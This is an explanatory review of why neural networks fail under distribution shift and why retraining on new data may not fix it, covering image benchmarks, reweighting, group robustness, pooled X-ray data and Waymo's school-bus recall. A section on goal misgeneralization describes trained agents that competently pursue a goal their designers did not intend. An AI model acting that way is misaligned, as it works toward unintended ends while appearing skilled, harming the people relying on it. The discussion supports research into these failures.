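D'Amour and colleagues found that identically trained networks often fail in different ways, so the training data alone doesn't decide which cues a network uses. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

To look for this, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and other random choices in training. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million images, and fine-tuned it on ImageNet 30 times with different seeds and initial output weights. They tested all 80 networks on ImageNet-C, which applies corruptions such as blur and pixelation to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar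 kinds of object in unusual settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy and the standard deviation across networks, with the ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% ± 0.7 | 51.5% ± 0.8 |
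| Contrast changed | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

The ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much in accuracy on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Two copies could easily score 17% and 22% on the pixelated images, and a developer could not tell which was which from the ordinary test, because accuracy on ordinary images had no clear correlation with accuracy on corrupted ones. Pretraining on more data raised BiT's accuracy on every test, but its copies still varied, and on images with changed contrast they varied more than the ResNet-50 copies.

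The same thing happened with a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned it ten times and tested the copies on a camera type missing from the training data. The copies differed more on the new camera than on the standard test set. Two of them had almost identical calibration (the match between confidence and accuracy) on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. Only 287 images came from the new camera, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample did not explain the difference.

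### How accuracy falls, and whether the ordinary test predicts it

The corruption results in the table are for the highest severity. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) applied ten kinds of damage at ten strengths to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and tested five networks of that time. Accuracy mostly declined gradually as the damage got stronger, rather than collapsing at some threshold. Many small patches scattered over an image reduced accuracy more than one large patch covering the same area.

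Lohn also cites results for Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser. In one set of recordings of people reading the news, it got 3% of words wrong, compared with 5% for human listeners. It got 23% wrong with Indian accents, compared with 22% for humans, and 43% wrong with simulated background noise, compared with 31%. Lohn concludes that such systems are less brittle than their reputation suggests, but too unreliable for critical uses even on familiar inputs. A classifier that processes ten images a second would need to be 99.999997% accurate to meet even the least strict failure-rate target in aviation, which is one failure in a thousand hours.

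Artificial corruptions may not resemble the shifts that occur in practice, so Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) built the *WILDS* benchmark from naturally occurring ones. Three of its datasets recur in later work. In iWildCam, models identify the species of animal in pictures from automatic cameras and are tested on cameras at new locations. In FMoW, they classify what a satellite image shows and are tested on images from later years, scored only on the region of the world where their accuracy is lowest. In Camelyon17, they predict whether a tissue sample contains a tumour and are tested on samples from a hospital that supplied no training data.

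A developer who cannot test on the new source would like to know whether the ordinary test score is at least a guide. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on familiar and shifted data. On many pairs of datasets, the results lay close to a straight line after a change of scale:

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy)

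Here Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. The constants a and b depend on the two datasets. If a is −0.5 and b is 1, a model with 80% accuracy on familiar data will have about 63% on the shifted data, and one with 95% will have about 87%, so improving the model narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between models on ImageNet-V2, a new test set collected by nearly the same procedure as ImageNet, and for 98.4% on FMoW. Training for longer, using more data from the same source or changing the model's size moved results along the line but not off it. On a new version of CIFAR-10, older methods such as nearest neighbours also followed the same line as neural networks.

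This is consistent with the finding that accuracy on ordinary images did not predict accuracy on corrupted ones. Miller and colleagues tested models that ranged from poor to excellent, while the 50 copies of ResNet-50 were within a few tenths of a percentage point of each other. Among models that differ so little, the line predicts almost no variation in accuracy on corrupted images, so random differences between copies can account for most of the variation observed.

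The linear trend also does not hold on some datasets. On Camelyon17, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance on this two-class task, to 95% on the new one. The spread remained when they averaged ten training runs of each model, and pretraining on ImageNet did not restore the correlation. Strong data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) reduced the spread but did not eliminate it.

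Models that do better on familiar data can even do worse on shifted data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found several datasets on which the models that did best on shifted data were not the best on familiar data. They point out that researchers who select models by their score on familiar data will discard these models, so they may never notice the pattern.

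Wrong labels are one possible cause. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), the correlation was positive for networks trained on coloured digits with few wrong labels and negative when there were many. The correlation also reversed on a version of FMoW with wrong labels. It stayed positive when training stopped before the networks had fitted the wrong labels.

### What larger models and broader data have changed

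The best image models now do far better on the older tests. *DINOv3* (2025) introduced a seven-billion-weight network trained on unlabeled images and compared it with its predecessor, DINOv2, and with rivals, including PEcore, which was trained with captions or similar weak labels. For each model, the researchers kept the weights fixed and trained only a new output layer on ImageNet photographs.

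| Test images | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | PEcore |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 87.3% | 88.4% | 89.3% |
| Paintings, sculptures and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 81.1% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| Sketches | 65.4% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Photographs chosen for difficulty (ImageNet-A) | 81.7% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| ObjectNet | 66.4% | 79.0% | 80.2% |

The copies of ResNet-50 lost 50 percentage points of accuracy between ImageNet and ObjectNet, while PEcore lost 9. The comparison is a little unfair because ObjectNet covers only 113 of ImageNet's classes, but that cannot explain most of the difference. Better accuracy on ordinary photographs cannot explain most of it either, since accuracy rose by 1.1 points on ImageNet from DINOv2 to DINOv3 and by 12.6 points on ObjectNet. Something about DINOv3's size, training method or data improved results on shifted images in particular.

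Training data now includes many of the shifts, which is part of the answer. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used the drawings and photographs they had sorted to measure this for CLIP. CLIP is a type of model that learns from web images and their captions, and classifies a picture by picking the best match from captions such as "a photo of a dog". They trained one CLIP model on 57 million photographs from the web, and another on an equally large random sample of web images.

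On test sets containing only drawings, paintings and other renditions, the model trained on photographs scored 17.8% and the other model scored 39.6%. On photographs, they scored 39.7% and 37.0%. Replacing 13 million of the 57 million training photographs with renditions raised the first model's accuracy on renditions from 17.8% to 40.8%. The relative disadvantage of training on photographs alone was about the same with 4 million images as with 57 million, so increasing the scale within that range did not remove it. Photographs did help somewhat, because models trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

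An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), had suggested the opposite. It removed the training images that most resembled the test images, and CLIP's accuracy barely fell. The later study explains that the removal had left about 11 million renditions of other things in the training data, enough for the model to learn what drawings look like in general.

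A fair test of web-trained models therefore needs images unlike anything common on the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) showed that the blur, noise and weather effects of ImageNet-C are easy to find in web collections, and designed six stranger distortions. The first rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and the second redraws it as short vertical lines. The third covers it with geometric shapes, and the fourth with small patches from other images. The fifth shifts parts of the image sideways, and the sixth alternates very bright and very dark squares. They applied each distortion at five strengths to ImageNet photographs from 16 broad classes, such as "dog" and "boat". They also tested 19 people in a laboratory, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds.

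| Model or observer | Average accuracy on LAION-C |
|---|---|
| Best image model (a large EVA transformer) | 67.5% |
| Best human observer | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% |
| Average human observer | 47.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9% |

Guessing would score about 6%. Even a large web-trained model that scored 99.8% on the undistorted photographs scored only 57% on the distorted ones. After fine-tuning on the distortions it reached 88%, so the distorted pictures still contained most of the information needed. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about the models that have replaced them.

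Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform people on unfamiliar distortions, whereas people were far ahead a few years earlier. Whether models or people do better depends on the distortion. On mosaics, the best human observer scored 58% and the best model in the published results scored 54%. When geometric shapes covered most of the object, the best model scored 81% and the best human observer 40%.

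The models probably got some of these answers from the background that was still visible. That works on LAION-C because its pictures come from ImageNet, and most of the strongest models had also trained on ImageNet photographs. The distortions are new, but objects still appear in their usual settings, such as boats on water. High scores on LAION-C are therefore good evidence that a model can cope with a new kind of visual damage, but weaker evidence that it can cope with an object in an unusual setting, such as a cow on a beach.

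Results on natural shifts are less impressive. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a mid-sized CLIP model on two WILDS datasets. On iWildCam, the method reached an F1 score, averaged over species, of 49.6% for familiar cameras and 38.1% for new ones. On FMoW, it reached 69.2% on familiar data and 42.8% in the worst region in later years. The FMoW gap reflects both the shift and the comparison of an average with a worst case. Larger models may do better, but broad pretraining alone was not enough for this one, which scored 11.0% on the new iWildCam cameras without fine-tuning.

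Fine-tuning can also undo some of the benefit of broad pretraining. Morelli and colleagues report that ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet raised CLIP's accuracy there from 68.3% to 81.3%, but lowered it on ImageNet-R from 77.7% to 71.3%. Their method, which limits how far the features can change, reached 82.9% on ImageNet and 78.5% on ImageNet-R.

Models that answer questions about images still struggle with some ordinary objects. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested ten such models on about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about objects that are marginal to the scene or look unusual for their kind. Both open and closed models did worse on these than on typical objects. But Lin and colleagues selected the objects partly because CLIP-like models matched them poorly with their names. This favours objects that are small, hidden or hard to see, so the drop may reflect difficulty as much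 as unfamiliarity.

### Language models with known training data

Outsiders rarely know what data a language model was trained on, so it is hard for them to tell whether a problem is new to the model. The model may solve an apparently new problem because its training data included a similar one, or fail for reasons unrelated to the problem's novelty.

For *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), researchers trained language models from scratch in DataAlchemy, an artificial environment where they controlled every example. They studied chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and changed the task, length and format of the test problems. The reasoning worked on problems like the training examples but broke down as the problems became less similar to them. In the researchers' explanation, the models had learned to produce steps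 resembling those in their training data, and such steps are useful only when the new problem is similar enough to that data.

The experiment establishes this for the models it trained, but the finding may not hold for the largest language models. Training only on narrow artificial tasks does little to favor methods that work more widely. But training on much of the web, and then on many kinds of problem, covers so many tasks and formats that a general method may be the easiest way to reduce the loss. The result is therefore not evidence of a fixed limit on what current models can do. It is a reason to test a model on changed versions of a problem before trusting its written steps, because fluent steps can accompany a wrong answer.

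In the CLIP experiments, the disadvantage of missing renditions stayed about the same when the amount of training data varied more than tenfold. Stronger evidence about reasoning could come from a similar experiment that increased the size of the model and the variety of its training tasks while keeping certain kinds of problem out of the data. If performance on those problems improved steadily, the breakdown would be due to small models and narrow data.

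### Capable agents that pursue the wrong aim

In all these examples, the network gets worse at its task. An agent, a system that chooses actions, can also fail while remaining skilled. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes capability misgeneralization, in which the agent acts incompetently in a new setting, from goal misgeneralization, in which it competently advances a goal its designers did not intend.

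Suppose an agent learns a video game by trial and error, with a reward for collecting a coin that is at the far right of every training level. "Get the coin" and "go to the far right" then produce the same behaviour and reward, just as grass and the shape of a cow can lead to the same label. If someone moves the coin to the middle of a level, an agent that learned to go to the far right will jump over every obstacle, pass the coin and stop at the right-hand wall, whereas an agent with a capability failure would fall into the first pit.

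*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated such failures in agents trained on Procgen, a collection of games that generate new levels automatically. This variety is meant to help agents cope with new levels, but the agents still failed after slight changes to the games. Training on more varied levels reduced the problem by helping the agents learn to distinguish the reward from things that usually accompany it.

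Greater competence does not necessarily help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers an agent that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the effects of its actions and one that estimates how desirable those effects are. Better predictions make the agent more competent, but if its desirability estimates are systematically wrong, that competence makes it more effective at reaching the wrong result. Progress on accuracy benchmarks is therefore not evidence of progress on this problem.

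*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces part of the problem to the usual training objective of maximizing average reward over many randomly generated levels. If the coin is away from the wall in 1% of training levels, an agent that always runs to the wall loses its reward only in those levels, so it still earns 99% of the best possible average. Training may stop within 1% of the optimum and leave the agent with the wrong goal.

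The alternative is to minimise the worst regret, where regret is the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent earns. In levels where the coin has been moved, an agent that runs to the wall has the maximum possible regret. Training that selects high-regret levels will keep presenting these until the agent learns to go for the coin. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximises the average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the worst expected regret.

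The researchers then compared the two approaches in small grid worlds, where an agent moves from square to square. Agents trained on random layouts learned the wrong goal. Agents trained with existing regret-based methods were more robust, although these methods did not always find the behaviour the theory requires. The approach also depends on the program that generates the layouts. If it never produces a layout where the intended goal and its substitute require different behaviour, both goals have the same regret, and training cannot favour the intended one.

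## Why can new cases still fail after they join the training set?

A network can keep failing on inputs from the new source even after joint retraining, which uses all the old and new examples together. The added examples can also make the network worse at its original task.

### A small share of the average

Suppose developers add 1,000 photographs taken in snow to 1,000,000 taken in dry weather. A network that gets every snow photograph wrong and all the others right is still 99.9% accurate. The errors also have little effect on the average loss. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 5% on each snow photograph, the loss on each is 3.0, but together they add only 0.003 to the average. Raising the probability of the correct class on the dry-weather photographs from 98.0% to 98.3% would lower the average loss by about as much as eliminating the loss on every snow photograph.

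This competition matters most when a network is too small to learn everything. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies, then tested whether the models could recall facts such as a person's birthplace or employer. A model with 70 million weights recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the text, and began to improve only above 30%. A model with 410 million weights, which had four times as many biographies to learn, recalled almost nothing at 30% but about 80% of the facts at 40%.

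Longer training barely helped. When biographies made up 20% of the training data, the smaller model was trained on each one about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none of them. Gu and colleagues compare a model with limited capacity to someone packing a knapsack. Training reduces the loss fastest by storing whatever lowers it most per unit of capacity, which means common patterns in web text until the biographies become frequent enough. If this is right, training on fewer biographies and repeating each one more often should help. When the researchers randomly dropped some of the biographies, the models memorised significantly more biographies in total.

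The 30% threshold is specific to these models and this number of biographies, and larger models need a smaller share. Biographies are also unusually hard, because learning one person's birthplace doesn't help with the next person's, whereas snow photographs have a lot in common. But Gu and colleagues found a similar sudden threshold when models had to calculate the slope between two points, which does follow a rule.

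### Giving the new examples more weight

The standard remedy for dilution is to multiply the loss on each new example by a weight w:

weighted loss = [sum of losses on old examples + w · (sum of losses on new examples)] / (number of examples)

In the snow example, w = 1,000 gives the two sets equal influence. Weighting works well for small models because they can't fit every example, and the weights determine which ones they get wrong. A large network may be able to fit every example, which would leave no training errors for the weights to affect.

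Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network labelled "dog", but after 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) there was no clear relationship. For each weighting, they took a majority vote of nine copies of the network. On average, 82% of these votes agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of copies that differed only in their random seed. The weights therefore seemed to matter no more than the random seed did.

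A network that fits every example has a loss close to zero on all of them, and a thousand times almost nothing is still very little. The loss never reaches exactly zero, however, so the weights might be expected to keep some influence. A classifier with a single input illustrates why it fades. Suppose the training data are a dog at x = 1 and a cat at x = −1, and the logit for "dog" is s(x − c), where c is the boundary between the classes and s is its steepness. If the dog has weight w, the best boundary for a large s is approximately

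c = −ln(w) / (2s)

With w = 256, the boundary is 0.28 from the midpoint when s = 10 and 0.028 when s = 100. Once the classifier gets both examples right, training can always reduce the loss further by increasing s, so the boundary moves back toward the midpoint whatever the weights are.

L2 regularisation, which penalises large network weights, stops this growth, and Byrd and Lipton found that it restored some of the effect. Batch normalisation also restored some, though they could not explain why. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and does not penalise large weights, restored none. Byrd and Lipton object that penalty strength is a strange way to control how much the new examples count. A developer who sets w = 1,000 would still have to find out by trial and error how much influence that weight has.

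Xu, Ye and Ruan later explained the fading theoretically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021). According to *Thumb on the Scale* (2025), they found that with common losses, weighting does not change the model that training finally reaches, but it can speed up training on imbalanced data. The 2025 paper also cites evidence that larger models respond less to weights than smaller ones, and that changing the form of the loss can overcome the problem.

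In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied the early benefit of reweighting with four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 training examples each and two with 10. Standard training separated the two common digits by step 40 but did not separate the two rare ones until step 183. With reweighting, the network made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, a network takes about √R times as long to tell rare classes apart as common ones, where R is the ratio of their sizes, so the delay is about 32-fold when R = 1,000. Weights proportional to √R remove the delay, but the model reaches the same final solution with or without them.

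Reweighting therefore works best with early stopping, which means ending training before the network has fitted all the training data. This may not be much of a restriction in practice. Byrd and Lipton also tested the language model BERT on pairs of sentences, and the effect of the most extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle, whereas developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four.

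### Learning the examples without the rule

After retraining, a network may classify all 1,000 snow photographs correctly and still fail on the next one, because it has memorised them. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) demonstrated this with networks trained to classify hair as blond or dark in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men, so a network could use gender as a shortcut.

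The researchers compared standard training with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Instead of the average loss, group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

minimise over the network's weights: max over groups g of (average loss in group g)

The groups here were the four combinations of hair colour and gender. The table gives accuracy on all test images and on the group with the lowest accuracy.

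| Training method | All test images | Worst group, training | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.8% | 99.9% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO | 94.7% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| Standard, strong L2 penalty | 95.8% | 40.4% | 37.8% |
| Group DRO, strong L2 penalty | 93.5% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 91.8% | 85.1% | 88.3% |

Without a strong penalty, both methods fitted almost every training image in every group, so group DRO had nothing left to improve. A penalty 1,000 times the usual strength prevented a perfect fit. Standard training then fitted the worst group poorly, while group DRO learned patterns that also worked on new images from that group. Combining the penalty with group DRO lowered accuracy on all test images by about one percentage point, and early stopping lowered it by three. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a stronger penalty did not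 help, but early stopping with group DRO raised the worst group's accuracy to 77.7%, compared with 66.0% for standard training stopped early.

A large network could in principle learn the general rule and memorise only the few examples that don't fit it. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied why large networks often don't do this. They trained networks of different widths on CelebA, weighting the training examples so that each group had equal influence. The narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of the test images in its worst group. Wide networks fitted the training data perfectly but misclassified more than 60% of the test images in their worst group.

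Their explanation is that training favours solutions that require less memorising. In the cow and camel example, the background indicates the right animal in 950 of every 1,000 training photographs, and the animal's shape does so in 900. A network that relies on the background therefore has 50 exceptions to memorise, compared with 100 for one that relies on shape. If training favours the solution with fewer exceptions, the network will learn to rely on the background, and giving the 50 exceptions more weight will only ensure that it memorises them.

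Simulations supported this account. Larger models did worse on the minority only when the majority was big enough and the shortcut was at least as informative as the real cue. When the groups were equal in size, larger models did better. The researchers therefore tried discarding majority examples instead of weighting the minority. A large model trained on less than 5% of the data then performed about as well as a small one trained on all of it, both on average and on the worst group. Byrd and Lipton had also found that removing examples of a class changed a network's predictions when weighting did not. But balancing the snow example this way would mean discarding 999,000 dry photographs and everything the network could have learned from them.

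In both studies the researchers knew which group each training image belonged to, as do developers who have just collected 1,000 snow photographs. The developers can also keep some of these photographs out of training and test the retrained network on them, which is the simplest way to find out whether it has learned about snow or only memorised the examples.

### Training for one shift and meeting another

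A good score on the held-back photographs still measures only how well the network handles photographs from the same source. If all 1,000 came from one town in one week, they share a camera, a landscape and a kind of snow, and the next unfamiliar input may be a foggy street somewhere else.

In *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023) trained networks to tell birds from cats using upright images and images rotated by 60°, then tested them on other angles between 30° and 150°. More training images steadily reduced the error for small rotations such as 30°, but for large ones such as 135° the error stayed relatively high and did not fall steadily. Similarly, networks trained on sharp and slightly blurred images coped with other mild blurring, but more data did not reliably help with severe blurring.

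Zhang and colleagues propose redefining "out of distribution" to fit these results. They measure the divergence between two sources by how differently classifiers can behave on them, and let ε be the largest divergence between any two training sources. A new source is out of distribution only if it diverges by more than ε from every mixture of the training sources. If a network trains on upright images and images rotated by 60°, for example, images rotated by 30° can be in distribution even though the network never trained on any, because some mixture of the two training sources may be within ε of them.

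For a source that is OOD in this sense, they prove a limit on the error:

error on new source ≤ weighted average error on training sources + δ + ε + disagreement between labelling rules

Here δ is the divergence between the new source and the closest mixture. More images from the same sources can lower only the first term, while adding a different source can also lower δ. The result is an upper limit on the error, so the error can be high when δ is large, but it won't necessarily be.

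The experiments with common remedies partly support this. Tuning the training settings did not help with the unseen rotations. Data augmentation increased the error when there were few training images but reduced it when there were many, especially at 135°. Pretraining on other images lowered the error, though at 135° the error still rose as the training set grew. Choosing training images that differed substantially from one another gave better results than the baseline, particularly with large training sets. For a driving system, this suggests that 1,000 photographs of snow, fog and glare in many places may help more than 1,000 from a single snowstorm.

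### When more new data makes the old task worse

New examples can also change how a network handles the inputs it was built for. *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* (De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) showed that adding a little OOD data can improve performance on the original task, but adding a lot makes it worse.

Their simplest example has two classes and a single measurement, which follows a bell curve in each class. The averages of the two classes lie equally far on either side of zero, so the best threshold between them is zero. The classifier doesn't know this and puts its threshold halfway between the two averages in its training data. It has n examples from the original source and m from an OOD source in which every measurement is higher by D, and treats them all alike. If s is the standard deviation within each class, the expected squared error of the threshold is

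(mD/(n + m))² + s²/(n + m)

The first term is the squared bias. OOD examples shift the threshold towards D, and the shift grows with their share. The second term is the variance, the random error of an average, which shrinks as the total number of examples grows. The table gives both terms for n = 100, D = 1.6 and s = 10.

| OOD examples (m) | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
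| 24 | 0.096 | 0.806 | 0.902 |
| 64 | 0.390 | 0.610 | 1.000 |
| 100 | 0.640 | 0.500 | 1.140 |
| 400 | 1.638 | 0.200 | 1.838 |

The first 24 OOD examples reduce the total error by about 10%. With more than 64, the error is higher than with none. In general, OOD data increases the error once its share of the training set exceeds s²/(nD²), which is 39% in this example. If D were 1 or less here, the share could never exceed that limit, and any amount of OOD data would help. If the classifier starts with 1,000 original examples instead of 100, the limit falls to 3.9%, or about 41 OOD examples, because there is little random error left to remove.

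The effect on the number of mistakes is much smaller. According to the formula that De Silva and colleagues derive for the same setting, the classifier gets 30.94% of original examples wrong with no OOD data, 30.93% with 28 OOD examples (the number that gives the lowest error) and 31.01% with 400. The example proves that the reversal is possible, but the change in error is small here because the two classes overlap so much that slightly misplacing the threshold adds few mistakes.

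Neural networks showed the same reversal in several tests. When the task was to tell upright birds from upright cats, adding slightly rotated images steadily reduced the error. Adding a small number of images rotated by 60° or 135° also reduced it, but the error had risen again by the point where rotated images outnumbered upright ones 20 to 1. Adding heavily blurred images caused similar reversals, as did adding sketches to a task with photographs. In an artificial test that added pictures of ships and trucks to the bird-and-cat task under the same two labels, pretraining and data augmentation lowered the error overall but did not prevent the rise.

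Shifted data does not always cause a reversal. CINIC-10 combines CIFAR-10 with shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten kinds of object. When De Silva and colleagues treated CIFAR-10 as the original task, adding ImageNet photographs steadily reduced the error, though more slowly than adding the same number of CIFAR-10 images did. This corresponds to a small D in the simple example. The reversal was also weaker or absent when the networks had plenty of original data. OOD data can then raise the error from the start, because there is little random error left to reduce.

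A developer who knows which examples are OOD can avoid most of the harm. De Silva and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the average losses on the original and OOD examples, and chose the weights by testing on held-out original data. With the best weights, OOD data no longer increased the error. The best weight on the original data was often close to 100% but never reached it, so even very different images were of some use.

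This result seems to contradict the finding that weights stop mattering in large networks. De Silva and colleagues suggest that weights still have an effect because the loss never reaches exactly zero. Byrd and Lipton's results suggest that training may also have ended before the effect faded.

### Pooling X-rays from two hospitals

Adding data from a second source can also create a shortcut that neither source contains on its own. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied this with four public collections of chest X-rays. For each of nine labels, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, they trained one network on a single collection and another on that collection plus a second one. They then tested both networks on images from both collections, one of which the first network had never seen.

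One study measured accuracy separately for patients with and without a condition at each of two hospitals and recorded the lowest of the four figures. In 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), this figure was lower when the model was trained on data from both hospitals than when it was trained on data from only one.

Their explanation starts with differences in how common diseases are in each collection. In the MIMIC collection, 6.8% of images are labelled "pneumonia", compared with 1.3% in the NIH collection. In a combined training set, a MIMIC image is therefore about five times as likely to have the label, so recognising the hospital helps the network predict it. But the hospital doesn't help distinguish between patients within it, and relying on it makes the network more likely to miss pneumonia in NIH patients and to predict it in healthy MIMIC patients.

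Networks can easily detect which hospital an X-ray came from. A network given only an 8-by-8-pixel patch from the centre of an image identified which of four collections the image came from 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Networks trained only to recognise disease also computed features that separated the hospitals almost perfectly, including hospitals missing from their training data. If networks use the hospital as a shortcut for predicting disease, adding a second hospital's data should help patients whom the shortcut classifies correctly and hurt the others. This happened in 37 of the 47 cases where adding the data did harm.

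Part of the drop may have a simpler cause. When a disease is rare, a network seldom gives it a probability above 50%, so it misses most patients who have it. Adding a hospital where the disease is even rarer lowers the probabilities further. The lowest accuracies were very poor to begin with (median 16% for pneumonia), and the harm did tend to be greater when the added hospital had a lower rate of disease.

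Compton and colleagues then removed healthy patients from one collection until the disease was equally common in both. Balancing the collections this way was better than just combining them in 45 of the 47 cases where adding a hospital had done harm, but it was also better than using a single hospital in only 33 of them. Balancing reduced the lowest accuracy in 26 of the 61 cases where adding a hospital had not done harm, probably because it discarded useful images.

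These results are compatible with Cohen and colleagues' finding that a model trained on several X-ray collections beat almost every model trained on one, because an overall score can improve while accuracy falls for one group of patients. A hospital that adds images from another hospital to its training set should therefore check accuracy separately for each of the four groups.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

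Outside the laboratory, it is often hard to tell why a fix failed. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has been trying since 2025 to stop its vehicles from illegally passing school buses that are picking up or dropping off children. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an evaluation on 17 October 2025, after a Waymo vehicle drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta. Waymo updated the software on all affected vehicles by 17 November and filed a formal recall on 10 December.

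NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes vehicles that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus, then moved off while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed that the update had made its vehicles better than human drivers in such situations. The company declined a request from authorities in Austin, Texas, to suspend service around schools there.

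The school district in Austin had also tried to help train the vehicles to stop for its buses, but this didn't work, according to the headline of a WIRED story excerpted on Briefly. The violations continued after the update and the recall. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) began investigating one that occurred on 12 January 2026.

Published counts of the incidents differ, mostly because they come from different dates. The Austin school district had documented 19 when NHTSA wrote to Waymo before the recall, while Waymo acknowledged at least 12 to the regulator in early December. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026), published on 6 January, gives the district's count as 20, and School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* gives it as 24 by the middle of that month. Education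 Week (2026) reported in January that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) gives 19 for Austin and six for Atlanta, figures that probably date from 2025 because both are below the January totals.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the remedy, a software update, was adequate and to look for the causes of the later incidents (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). NHTSA says that most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo had completed the update, though the total is hidden in the public version of its filing (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). The later incidents show that the problem continued, but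 their majority does not prove that the update had no effect, because the earlier evaluation was open for one month before the update and almost a year after it.

Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March 2026. This may reflect a real improvement, but a vehicle can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation.

Nobody has publicly established the cause. The public record does not show whether the update involved retraining a network, changing a hand-written rule or both, or whether Waymo used anything from the Austin effort in training. In the cases the recall report describes, the vehicle had already stopped or slowed down for the bus. If the error was in deciding when to start moving again, more pictures of school buses might not have corrected it.

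## Why does training on new data alone damage earlier accuracy?

Fine-tuning a driving system only on images of snow may make it worse on dry roads. The network uses the same weights for every input, so changing them to correct one output also alters others.

### How learning one input changes the output on another

Suppose a network with a single output f(x) trains on a new input B whose target is y, and the loss is half the squared error. The gradient ∇f(B) lists how much the output on B would change for a small change in each weight. One gradient step with step size η changes the weights by

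Δw = −η · (f(B) − y) · ∇f(B)

To find the effect on an old input A, multiply each weight's change by that weight's influence on f(A) and add up the results:

change in f(A) ≈ −η · (f(B) − y) · [∇f(A) · ∇f(B)]

The product in square brackets is the overlap of the two gradients. If the two outputs depend on different weights, it is zero and the step does not change the output on A. If it is large, the step also changes the output on A, whether or not that output was already right. This sometimes helps, for example when both outputs were too high and the step lowers both. But if the training data leave out A, no later step corrects a harmful change.

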